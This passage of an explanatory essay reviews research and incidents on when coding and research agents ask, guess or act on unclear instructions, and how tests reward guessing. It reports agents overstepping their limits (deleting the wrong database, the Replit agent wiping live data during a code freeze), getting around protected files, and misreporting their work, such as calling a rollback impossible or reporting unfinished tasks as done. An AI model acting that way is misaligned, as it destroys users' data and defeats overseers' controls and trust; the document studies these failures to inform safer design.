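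Suppose the manager assigns the database job at six in the evening and goes home. If the agent stops at 6:02 to ask a question, he won't see it until nine the next morning. He can answer in a minute, but the job has been delayed by almost 15 hours. The agent could have avoided most of that delay by asking before he left, or by working on whatever didn't depend on the answer.

### How people rate an assistant that asks

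The few user studies on whether questions annoy people are fairly encouraging. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared people's experience of a language model with and without clarifying questions. Those who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the result. Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They rated its responses 5.6 for usefulness on average, compared with 5.4 without questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

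They also found it no more demanding to evaluate the response (3.6 with questions, 3.8 without, a difference that could again be due to chance). That rating covers only the effort of judging the response, so it doesn't measure how much of a burden the questions were.

Double-checking less saves the user time if the questions made the response more accurate. But some responses that followed a question still broke one of the user's requirements, and a user who feels understood may be less likely to catch the mistake.

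*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) studied tasks closer to a coding agent's work. Its 33 participants, all with programming experience, each worked on a software task with agents and then rated them. One agent had been trained with rewards for asking well, and it asked questions in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. They often complained that the other agents, one of them based on GPT-5, asked too few.

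So asking nearly every time didn't put most of these people off. But participants also felt they had to make more effort, and some complained of excessive or generic questions. When they couldn't supply a detail, the agent sometimes got stuck repeating itself. The estimates used in training for how much effort a question takes didn't fully match what participants felt. Participants in a paid study have also set the time aside, whereas a programmer with a deadline may be less patient.

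An agent that avoids questions can still burden the user. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload (83%) and mental effort (72%). Yet half of the respondents found five or more kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding, even though they also said that agents had lightened their workload. Much of the strain came from understanding and checking work they hadn't produced. They often encountered agents that reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken (41%), or that produced plausible but incorrect output (39%). Even a correct guess therefore takes the user time to check.

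None of these studies shows how many minutes of a user's time one question is worth, which the rule requires. Researchers who build agents often assume a number or leave it out. Dong and colleagues, for instance, set their own penalty for each question. *CONTRA* (2026), a method that selects the questions most likely to change a coding agent's program, leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

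*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent a budget of the user's attention for a whole task and has people judge how burdensome the questions are. It makes separate comparisons between agents that ask the same number of questions and between agents that impose the same total burden. The distinction matters because "Delete it, yes or no?" and "Can you describe how your team uses its databases?" each count as one question, though the second takes more effort to answer.

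### Scale AI's experiment

Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could do at least partly when they had all the information, and removed some of that information. They took the tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use a variety of online tools; TheAgentCompany, in which they do office jobs in a simulated software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which they repair real programs.

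A language model first split each instruction into pieces of information. For each piece, it estimated how badly the task would fail without it and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces that mattered and were hard to guess. In a payroll task, for example, they deleted the direction to calculate each employee's earnings. The agent still received the attendance data and pay rates, and still had to make a spreadsheet with a column for total earnings.

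The researchers ran agents on each altered task and used the results, rather than the language model's judgment, to decide how serious the gap was. In the final set of 285 tasks, agents consistently failed in 121, got mixed results in 94 and reliably worked out the missing information in 70. The last group is useful because an agent that asks a question there is interrupting the user unnecessarily.

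The agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user had the original instruction, answered questions about the missing information, and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked. It also shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of three attempts when it could ask.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: asked | Gain | TheAgentCompany: asked | Gain | SWE-Bench Pro: asked | Gain |
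|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 87% | 6.5 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 79% | 5.9 | 11% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31 | 48% | 7.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 18% | 4.8 | 12% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 32% | 4.2 | 0% | −1 |

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on all three tests. On MCP-Atlas, it asked about 480 over 300 runs, while Sonnet 4.5 asked 186, and each solved 32 more of the 100 tasks than it had without asking. GPT-5.2 gained the least per question on that test and tied with Sonnet 4.5 for the lowest gain on TheAgentCompany. A user could reasonably find its questions tiresome on these tests.

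On SWE-Bench Pro, the same habit helped. GPT-5.2 gained more per question than any other model and solved 91% of the tasks when it could ask. Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and solved 79% with or without a user. The difference was largest on the 31 tasks where the missing information was critical. GPT-5.2 solved none of these without asking and 71% when it could ask. Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 45% to 48%, although it had solved 96% with the full instructions. The few questions it spared the user were a small benefit compared with the tasks it left unsolved.

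It's not clear why the same model asked in 73% of runs on one test and 11% on another. A coding agent can often find what it needs in the program and its tests, which may be why Sonnet 4.5 did well without asking on most of the repair tasks. The two tests also used different harnesses, and in AM-Bench, changing only the harness changed how often the same models asked.

The percentages need some caution. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions on MCP-Atlas, an average of 1.11 for each run in which it asked. That means it asked in about 168 of 300 runs, or 56% instead of 73%. The higher figure may count tasks on which it asked in at least one of three runs. The discrepancy doesn't much affect the contrast with SWE-Bench Pro.

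Most models did worse than they had with the full instructions, even when the user always replied. Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge the questions, and the most common fault it found was asking several things at once. This complicates the advice to ask questions together, though numbered questions in one message are easier to answer than several tangled into one sentence. Of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked, the judge flagged unnecessary questions in 38% and a misread reply in 30%. For Gemini 3 Flash, both figures were 8%, but the judge flagged it more often for asking too little (31%, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2).

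Agents did worse with vague wording than with missing information. In a separate check on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% when the researchers deleted a piece of information, but only 19% when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". With vague wording, agents were more likely to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion could alert them that something was missing. The final 285 tasks all use deletion, so the results may overstate how well agents do when users write things like "clean up the old staging database".

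Prompting an agent to plan first led it to ask more questions but did not improve its work. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked about 50% more questions with a prompt that made it write a plan than with a simpler prompt. It solved 37% of the tasks with the planning prompt and 40% with the simpler one.

### Telling the agent that its user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time is more valuable. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas 300 times with each of four prompts. One was the usual prompt, and the others added a note that the user was waiting to answer, busy but available, or an executive occupied with high-stakes work.

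The average checkpoint score, which is the percentage of a task's requirements that the agent met, was 39.3 when the agent had no user to ask. The last column is the total gain over all 300 runs divided by the number of questions. It shows how much a question added, on average, to the score of a single run.

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in average score | Gain in one run per question |
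|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 38 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 29 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 | 30 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 40 |

The agent asked less than half as often when the note described a busy executive as when it described a user who was waiting. The gain fell by only a third, so on average the questions it dropped were less useful than the ones it kept. How often it asked also depended partly on the task. It asked 0.99 times per run when critical information was missing and the user was waiting, and 0.22 times when it could infer the missing information and the user was an executive.

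Compared with the usual prompt, however, telling the agent about the busy executive cut its questions by a third and its gain by 28%, so it dropped useful questions almost as readily as poor ones. Telling it that the user was available led to 55 more questions than the usual prompt but only half a point more gain.

The notes also included instructions about when to ask. In the note about the waiting user, the instruction was not to guess. In the note about the executive, it was to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The experiment therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 could follow such instructions. A better test of whether an agent takes the user's time into account would be to tell it only that the executive is in meetings all day.

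Whether the agent was right to ask the busy executive so much less depends on the value of the user's time. Pu and colleagues counted questions but left valuing that time to future work. We can estimate how much time a question would have to take to outweigh its benefit. The agent asked the waiting user 142 more questions than the busy executive, and its average score was 8.9 points higher. Over 300 runs, that is about 19 points of a single run's score per extra question. If a fully completed task is worth V minutes to the user, each extra question is worth about 0.19 × V minutes.

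| Time each question takes the user | The extra questions are worthwhile if the task is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 12 minutes, including the return to his own work | 64 minutes |

The agent was right to leave the executive alone for a ten-minute errand unless he could answer very quickly, but for a morning's work it should have asked him the extra questions even at 12 minutes each. Both conclusions assume that a half-finished task is worth half as much as a finished one, which is often untrue. A payroll with half the employees missing may be worth nothing, so a question that lets the agent complete it could be worth more than the table indicates.

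The simulated user also replied immediately and never lost patience, so the experiment did not measure delay or annoyance. Newer models, which may ask more or less often, have since replaced all five that Pu and colleagues tested.

### What happens with real users

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions with real users to see how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification and how often the user interrupted it. Both happened more often on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

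One of Anthropic's main results is that Claude asks "more than twice as often" on the most complex tasks. Anthropic compares this rate both with how often users interrupt Claude and with how often Claude asks on the simplest tasks. Both comparisons appear in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, the first in the summary and the second in a later passage. News reports differ in how they present the result. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents it as a comparison with simple tasks, while Cosmic, a software company, presents it as a comparison with user interruptions.

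Cosmic also reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. If the first figure is correct, Claude must have asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks. Cosmic is a vendor, so its figures are weaker evidence than Anthropic's own statements.

An agent that asks more on harder tasks does roughly what the rule recommends, since its guesses on those tasks are more likely to be wrong. Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks.

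The comparison with interruptions is harder to interpret. A user can't interrupt an agent that has already stopped to ask him something, so frequent questions could reduce interruptions without pleasing anyone. The reasons for stopping also vary a lot. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
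|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step himself | 7% |
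| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, although many of the choices between approaches probably also depended on something the user hadn't said. In some of the other cases, such as when it needed a password, Claude had little choice but to stop.

About a third of the interruptions gave Claude missing context or corrected it. In some of these cases, Claude probably should have asked first, such as when a programmer stops it to say that staging_2024 is still in use. In others, Claude may have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, or may have made a mistake.

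Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. This doesn't necessarily mean they were more annoyed, because they were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step, which gave them more occasion to step in later. They may also have given it harder work.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent may need less help, though the employees probably also learned to give clearer instructions.

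Anthropic's figures don't show how users felt about the questions or how often an answer changed what Claude did. A company could use its own records to estimate the second. If users nearly always pick the option Claude recommends, many questions probably weren't worth the interruption. If they often pick another one, Claude should perhaps ask more.

### Stating an assumption instead

An agent can also spare the user an interruption by stating its assumptions and carrying on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined how often deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, do this.

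Wen and colleagues began with three junior researchers who used such an agent for two weeks and rephrased their questions until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information missing from the first. Most often this was the question's scope, such as a period or population (45%), followed by the precise technical term (37%) and what the researcher wanted from the answer (33%). The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests.

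They sorted each response by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table gives the range across the three tests when all three kinds of information were missing.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
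| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only one kind of information was missing, the agents asked even less. In 19 of the 27 combinations of agent, test and missing information, the agent asked no questions. The highest rate of asking in the other eight was 9.5%.

On one test, the agents' scores for covering what the user wanted fell by 60–65% when all the relevant information was missing. For example, when a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu's answer drifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user who checked the sources would have found little wrong. He would have had to read enough of the report to realize that it answered a different question, then work out what he had left out and start again.

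Stating an assumption didn't seem to help the answers. In three of four comparisons, they lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice that anything was missing. But the agents probably noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, so their answers would have been worse whatever they did. The scores also leave out the main advantage of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. If a report begins "I have assumed that you mean bleeding in the lungs", a user who meant something else can stop reading after that sentence.

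That helps more with a report than with a deleted database, since he can discard the report. But if the search takes half an hour, he might well prefer to be asked at the start. Wen and colleagues didn't have anyone answer the agents' questions, so we can't compare the results of asking and assuming. They also didn't test closed commercial research systems, which may ask more.

The agents in the last column never weighed the user's time against the risk of a mistake, so telling them that he was free all afternoon would probably have made little difference to whether they asked a question.

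## Acting first on live systems: coding agents and incomplete instructions

A user can discard a mistaken report, but an agent's mistakes on a live system, meaning servers or data that people are using at the time, may take effect before the user reads about them. A newcomer who tests limits can watch how her colleagues react and stop, but an agent may run a deletion command that finishes before anyone can react.

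### When a trial is a good way to find out

If someone can undo an action, it affects little else in the meantime, and a mistake would show up quickly, acting before asking is a sound way to learn. Switching off the staging_old database meets the first condition because the data stay where they are. It meets the second unless another program depends on the database. If the company's payment page depends on it and goes down, switching the database back on won't recover the lost sales.

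The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that staging_old is the right database. It switches the database off, waits a week and deletes it if nobody complains. If someone complains in time, switching it back on takes five minutes. If rebuilding a deleted database takes 60 minutes, this plan takes less time on average than asking a three-minute question, as long as there is at least an 82% chance that someone would notice a mistake within the week. If rebuilding takes 600 minutes, the chance has to be at least 98%. The finance report that uses staging_2024 runs once a year, so the chance that it would fail in any given week is about 2%, and a week without complaints would be almost no evidence that the database is safe to delete.

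### What agents do when the target is unclear

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of infrastructure task, such as deleting old branches of a program's code or rolling back a release. They modeled each task on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behavior of a tool. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 32 versions of each task's instruction, or 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether they describe a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would affect other people. The actual system and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions of a task.

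An agent could cross a boundary in two ways. It could change the wrong target, for example by deleting staging_2024 when the manager meant staging_old. It could also change too much, for example by deleting all of staging_old when he wanted only the stale tables removed. A single run could do both. Naming the database exactly should prevent the first mistake, but it doesn't specify how much the agent may delete.

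The table shows results for five combinations of harness and model.

| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Crossed a boundary (all runs) | Crossed a boundary (runs in which it acted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83% | 2% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 11% | 32% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 38% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 45% | 27% | 56% |
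| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32% | 33% | 68% |

The range in the last column, 55.8–67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted, although the paper's summary presents it as a share of all runs. Agents crossed a boundary in 27–46% of all runs.

The agents that asked more did less damage overall, but mostly because they acted less. When they did act, they were about as likely to cross a boundary as DeepSeek V4, which almost never asked. If they had asked only when they would have guessed wrong, their remaining actions should have been safer. However, DeepSeek V4 may be better at the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

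Unclear targets caused the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were safe. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 9% were safe, and agents changed the wrong thing in 75%. Vagueness about the action caused less harm, lowering the share of safe runs from 51% to 29%. Even when the instruction named the target exactly, agents did more than necessary in 31% of the runs in which they acted.

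Agents did ask more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues think this is because an agent can see the possible targets and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague request for action gives it nothing specific to ask about. The harness mattered, as it did in AM-Bench. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run without asking.

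Describing more serious consequences made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Under the rule for asking, they should have been much more cautious on the shared systems. One possible explanation is that only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way.

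The type of task mattered much more than the warning. On tasks that changed one self-contained object, such as a file or a branch, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14–38% of runs. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control tasks and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, where one setting can affect many services.

Ji and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about what makes guessing worse than about how often current agents guess, and its rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. They ran the agents in isolated containers with approval switched off, and a company's own systems contain clues that a container lacks. Two of the three models were also small and cheap.

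### Telling the agent what it may do

A user can try to prevent such mistakes by stating the limits of a task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the company's production passwords. Three of the four products in the study deleted the backup.

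The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one had a "Scope of consent" section stating what the agent was allowed to do. When Claude Code ran on GLM-4.6, another company's model, removing that section raised the number of scenarios with out-of-scope actions from none to 13 (17.1%). With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The section was a whole block of the prompt, not the single sentence described in Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*.

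The effect was much smaller in a broader test. Across 500 scenarios that also varied the style of the request, the files and the distractions, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of cases with no stated limit and 11.8% with an explicit one. That difference could easily be due to chance. Stating the limits takes little effort, so it's still worth doing, but users shouldn't rely on it. They also have to think of the limits first, so someone who has forgotten that staging_2024 exists won't tell the agent to leave it alone.

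The choice of product made a larger difference. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, took out-of-scope actions in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less.

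The researchers had switched off interactive confirmation for the tests, including in OpenHands, so its tools or built-in instructions may explain the difference, rather than its asking. OpenHands also did badly on clean-up tasks like the one in the database example. In a repeat of the experiment, it overstepped in 20% of about 50 runs on these tasks, compared with 8% of 25 for Claude Code, though a difference between such small samples could be chance.

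### Acting on a question, and acting before reading

Some agents act when the user hasn't asked for any action. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had a language model continue as the user. Agents find this kind of test harder to recognize than an invented scenario. A judge found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and the agents hardly ever said they might be in a test.

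In one experiment, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra still changed files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When a user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was feasible and that it had already built it. The counts include harmless edits to comments and documentation, and programmers can usually undo file edits. The average overreach across all the experiments was only about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

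The agents were more persistent when a protected file blocked a task. They got around the protection in 87–94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. After the researchers added a written rule against doing this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

Agents also act before reading what their actions depend on. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checked which files agents opened before they wrote code, moved or deleted files, or ran programs. In one task, agents had to find and remove a file that didn't belong in a folder. They sometimes deleted the wrong file without checking which other files used it.

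Agents failed the reading test in 22–33% of cases when writing code and in up to 98.5% when running or testing programs. The test also counts unnecessary reading as a failure, so these figures overstate how often agents read too little. But the researchers also examined the runs and found that agents tended to act before reading. If an agent hasn't looked for a second database, it has no reason to ask which one the user meant.

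Do and colleagues then tried two remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Written rules, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files, reduced reading failures in one harness from 52% to 39%, but the agent failed more tasks. Choosing a small set of specialized tools and rules for each task worked better. It reduced reading failures to 21% in that harness and from 60% to 44% in another, and task failures fell in both. One tool can change a single function without rewriting the rest of the file. In the second harness, agents could still bypass the new tools because the general ones remained available.

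### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without approval.

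The agent then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would be impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he also said that users can restore a backup with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

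Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored his orders, and most of Masad's remedies limit what an agent can do when it ignores them. That seems the right response, because the instruction not to touch the live system was clear. An agent that was better at asking about ambiguity might still have deleted the database.

The companies involved in the second incident disagree about its cause. Reuters reported, citing the Financial Times, that a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

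Amazon blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. By its account, the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* says Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise.

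The two explanations of the December outage could both be true. Playtech.ro, relaying another outlet's account, reports that Kiro had inherited an engineer's broad access, which let it bypass a two-person approval requirement. In that case, the agent chose a drastic repair and the access settings failed to stop it. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which is fair. But a company may give an engineer broad access partly because it trusts her not to rebuild a whole system to fix a small fault, and it may not have the same reason to trust an agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

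### Permission prompts and tired users

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve every step. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative, Claude Code still required approval for every file change and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

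Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless.

An Anthropic experiment described by Hyrax, a software blog, provides better evidence. Testers blocked a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because its auto mode uses such a classifier in place of the user's approval.

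If the figures are right, fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands. Many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. People mostly report things that go wrong, so these counts don't show how risky either practice is.

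Better approval prompts might help. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes without reviewing them when short of time. The paper suggests that a prompt should show whether the user can recover from the action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the software's warning above the agent's description, because a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command.

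People seem to examine plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but a plan can show the user an assumption that a prompt for a single command leaves out. A classifier may also miss that assumption, since it can detect a dangerous command without information about which database the manager had in mind.

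### Dry runs, copies and backups

Other safeguards depend less on someone paying attention when the agent acts. A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. A staging copy lets the agent try the command on data that nobody is using. A backup lets someone restore the data afterwards. The table shows how each would help with the two kinds of mistake in UnderSpecBench.

| Safeguard | Wrong database | Too much deleted |
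|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Helps if the user remembers the other database | Helps if the prompt shows the full effect |
| Dry run | Seldom helps, because the list looks correct | Helps if someone reads the list |
| Staging copy | Seldom helps, because the copy has no real users to complain | Helps if someone checks the result |
| Backup | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

Only the backup works if nobody notices the mistake in advance, but someone still has to notice it before the backup expires. The agent must also be unable to delete the backup. In a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, an agent was reportedly working on a staging task when it deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. Calling a system "staging" doesn't protect production if the agent has the password to both. Ji and colleagues cite this case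 as an example of a limit that the user intended but nothing enforced.

A backup can't undo everything. Restoring a database doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or undo the hours customers spent without a service, and it may lose whatever people entered after the last copy. The Replit case shows that an agent can also be wrong about whether the data are recoverable. Someone should therefore test the restore procedure before the agent starts, instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

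### Asking only before steps that are hard to undo

A developer can combine these safeguards by sorting actions in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Like the Harvard hospitals' list, this makes the agent stop at certain points however confident it is.

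*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, works much like this. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. Writing elsewhere requires approval because an agent that could freely edit its own configuration might change its own permissions.

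Acting first can save time when mistakes are easy to undo. If a mistake takes five minutes to fix and a question takes three, asking saves time only when the agent is less than 40% sure. An agent choosing between two equally likely databases is 50% sure, so it should switch one off without asking, provided that a mistake would soon become obvious and wouldn't disrupt anyone's work.

Acting first also gives the user something concrete to correct. A programmer may find it easier to reject a bad edit than to answer an abstract question about how he wants the code to look. The agent also keeps working while he is in a meeting. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. But teams that adopt it early may have already been more productive, and the number of changes doesn't show how useful they were.

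Users might also read prompts more carefully if there are fewer of them. Suppose a clean-up takes 40 commands and only three are hard to undo. If the agent asks only before those three, the user sees three prompts instead of 40 and has less reason to start approving everything automatically.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reversible. If the categories are too broad, the software will interrupt harmless work, and if they are too detailed, someone has to keep maintaining them. Limiting an agent to one folder doesn't remove this difficulty, because practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace and still did more than the task required. The extra edits are easy to undo if the software keeps earlier versions of the files, but may be hard to undo if it doesn't.

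For the clean-up, the agent could copy staging_old to storage that it has no permission to erase, switch the database off and tell the manager what it has done. It would ask him before deleting anything. If he doesn't reply for a week, the company pays for a little extra disk space.

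## How tests and training reward guessing, and attempts to reward asking

Many of the tests developers use to compare models include no manager to answer questions. On those tests, an agent that stops to ask the manager about staging_old leaves the task unfinished and scores zero, while an agent that picks one of the two databases at random has an even chance of a full point. Even in AM-Bench, a test about missing information, nobody replied to the agents. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores highest will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

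### Points for guessing

Most tests of language models mark each answer only as right or wrong, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

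p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

If a test penalizes wrong answers but doesn't state the penalty, a model can't tell how cautious to be. If the test states a confidence threshold, the best policy is to answer whenever confidence is above it. The paper proposes adding such thresholds to established tests, including SWE-bench, which grades agents' repairs to real programs as right or wrong. Adding a separate honesty test would not stop the established tests from rewarding guesses.

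This argument compares guessing with silence, but an agent can often ask. Suppose the test supplies a user whose reply settles the matter. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a question costs c points. Asking then earns 1 − c, so guessing is better only if

p > 1 − c/(1 + k).

This is the basic rule for asking, with the loss measured in points. The table shows how confident an agent should be before it guesses, when asking a question takes 0.1 points off its score.

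| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed if the alternative is silence | Confidence needed if the alternative is a question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 97.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 99% |

Having a user to ask makes a large difference even when wrong answers carry no penalty, as the top row shows. If the penalty for asking is smaller than the reward for a right answer, asking is also better than saying "I don't know", which an agent should then do only if the user can't help. As in the database example, the thresholds are a little lower if the user's replies are unreliable.

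The penalty for asking a question also has to be about right. If there is no penalty, an agent scores best by asking at the slightest doubt, so the test rewards it for pestering its user.

### What raters and instructions reward

Developers also train models on people's judgments. Usually, raters compare replies, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters don't see how the conversation continues, they can judge an answer, but not the better answer that a clarifying question would have led to.

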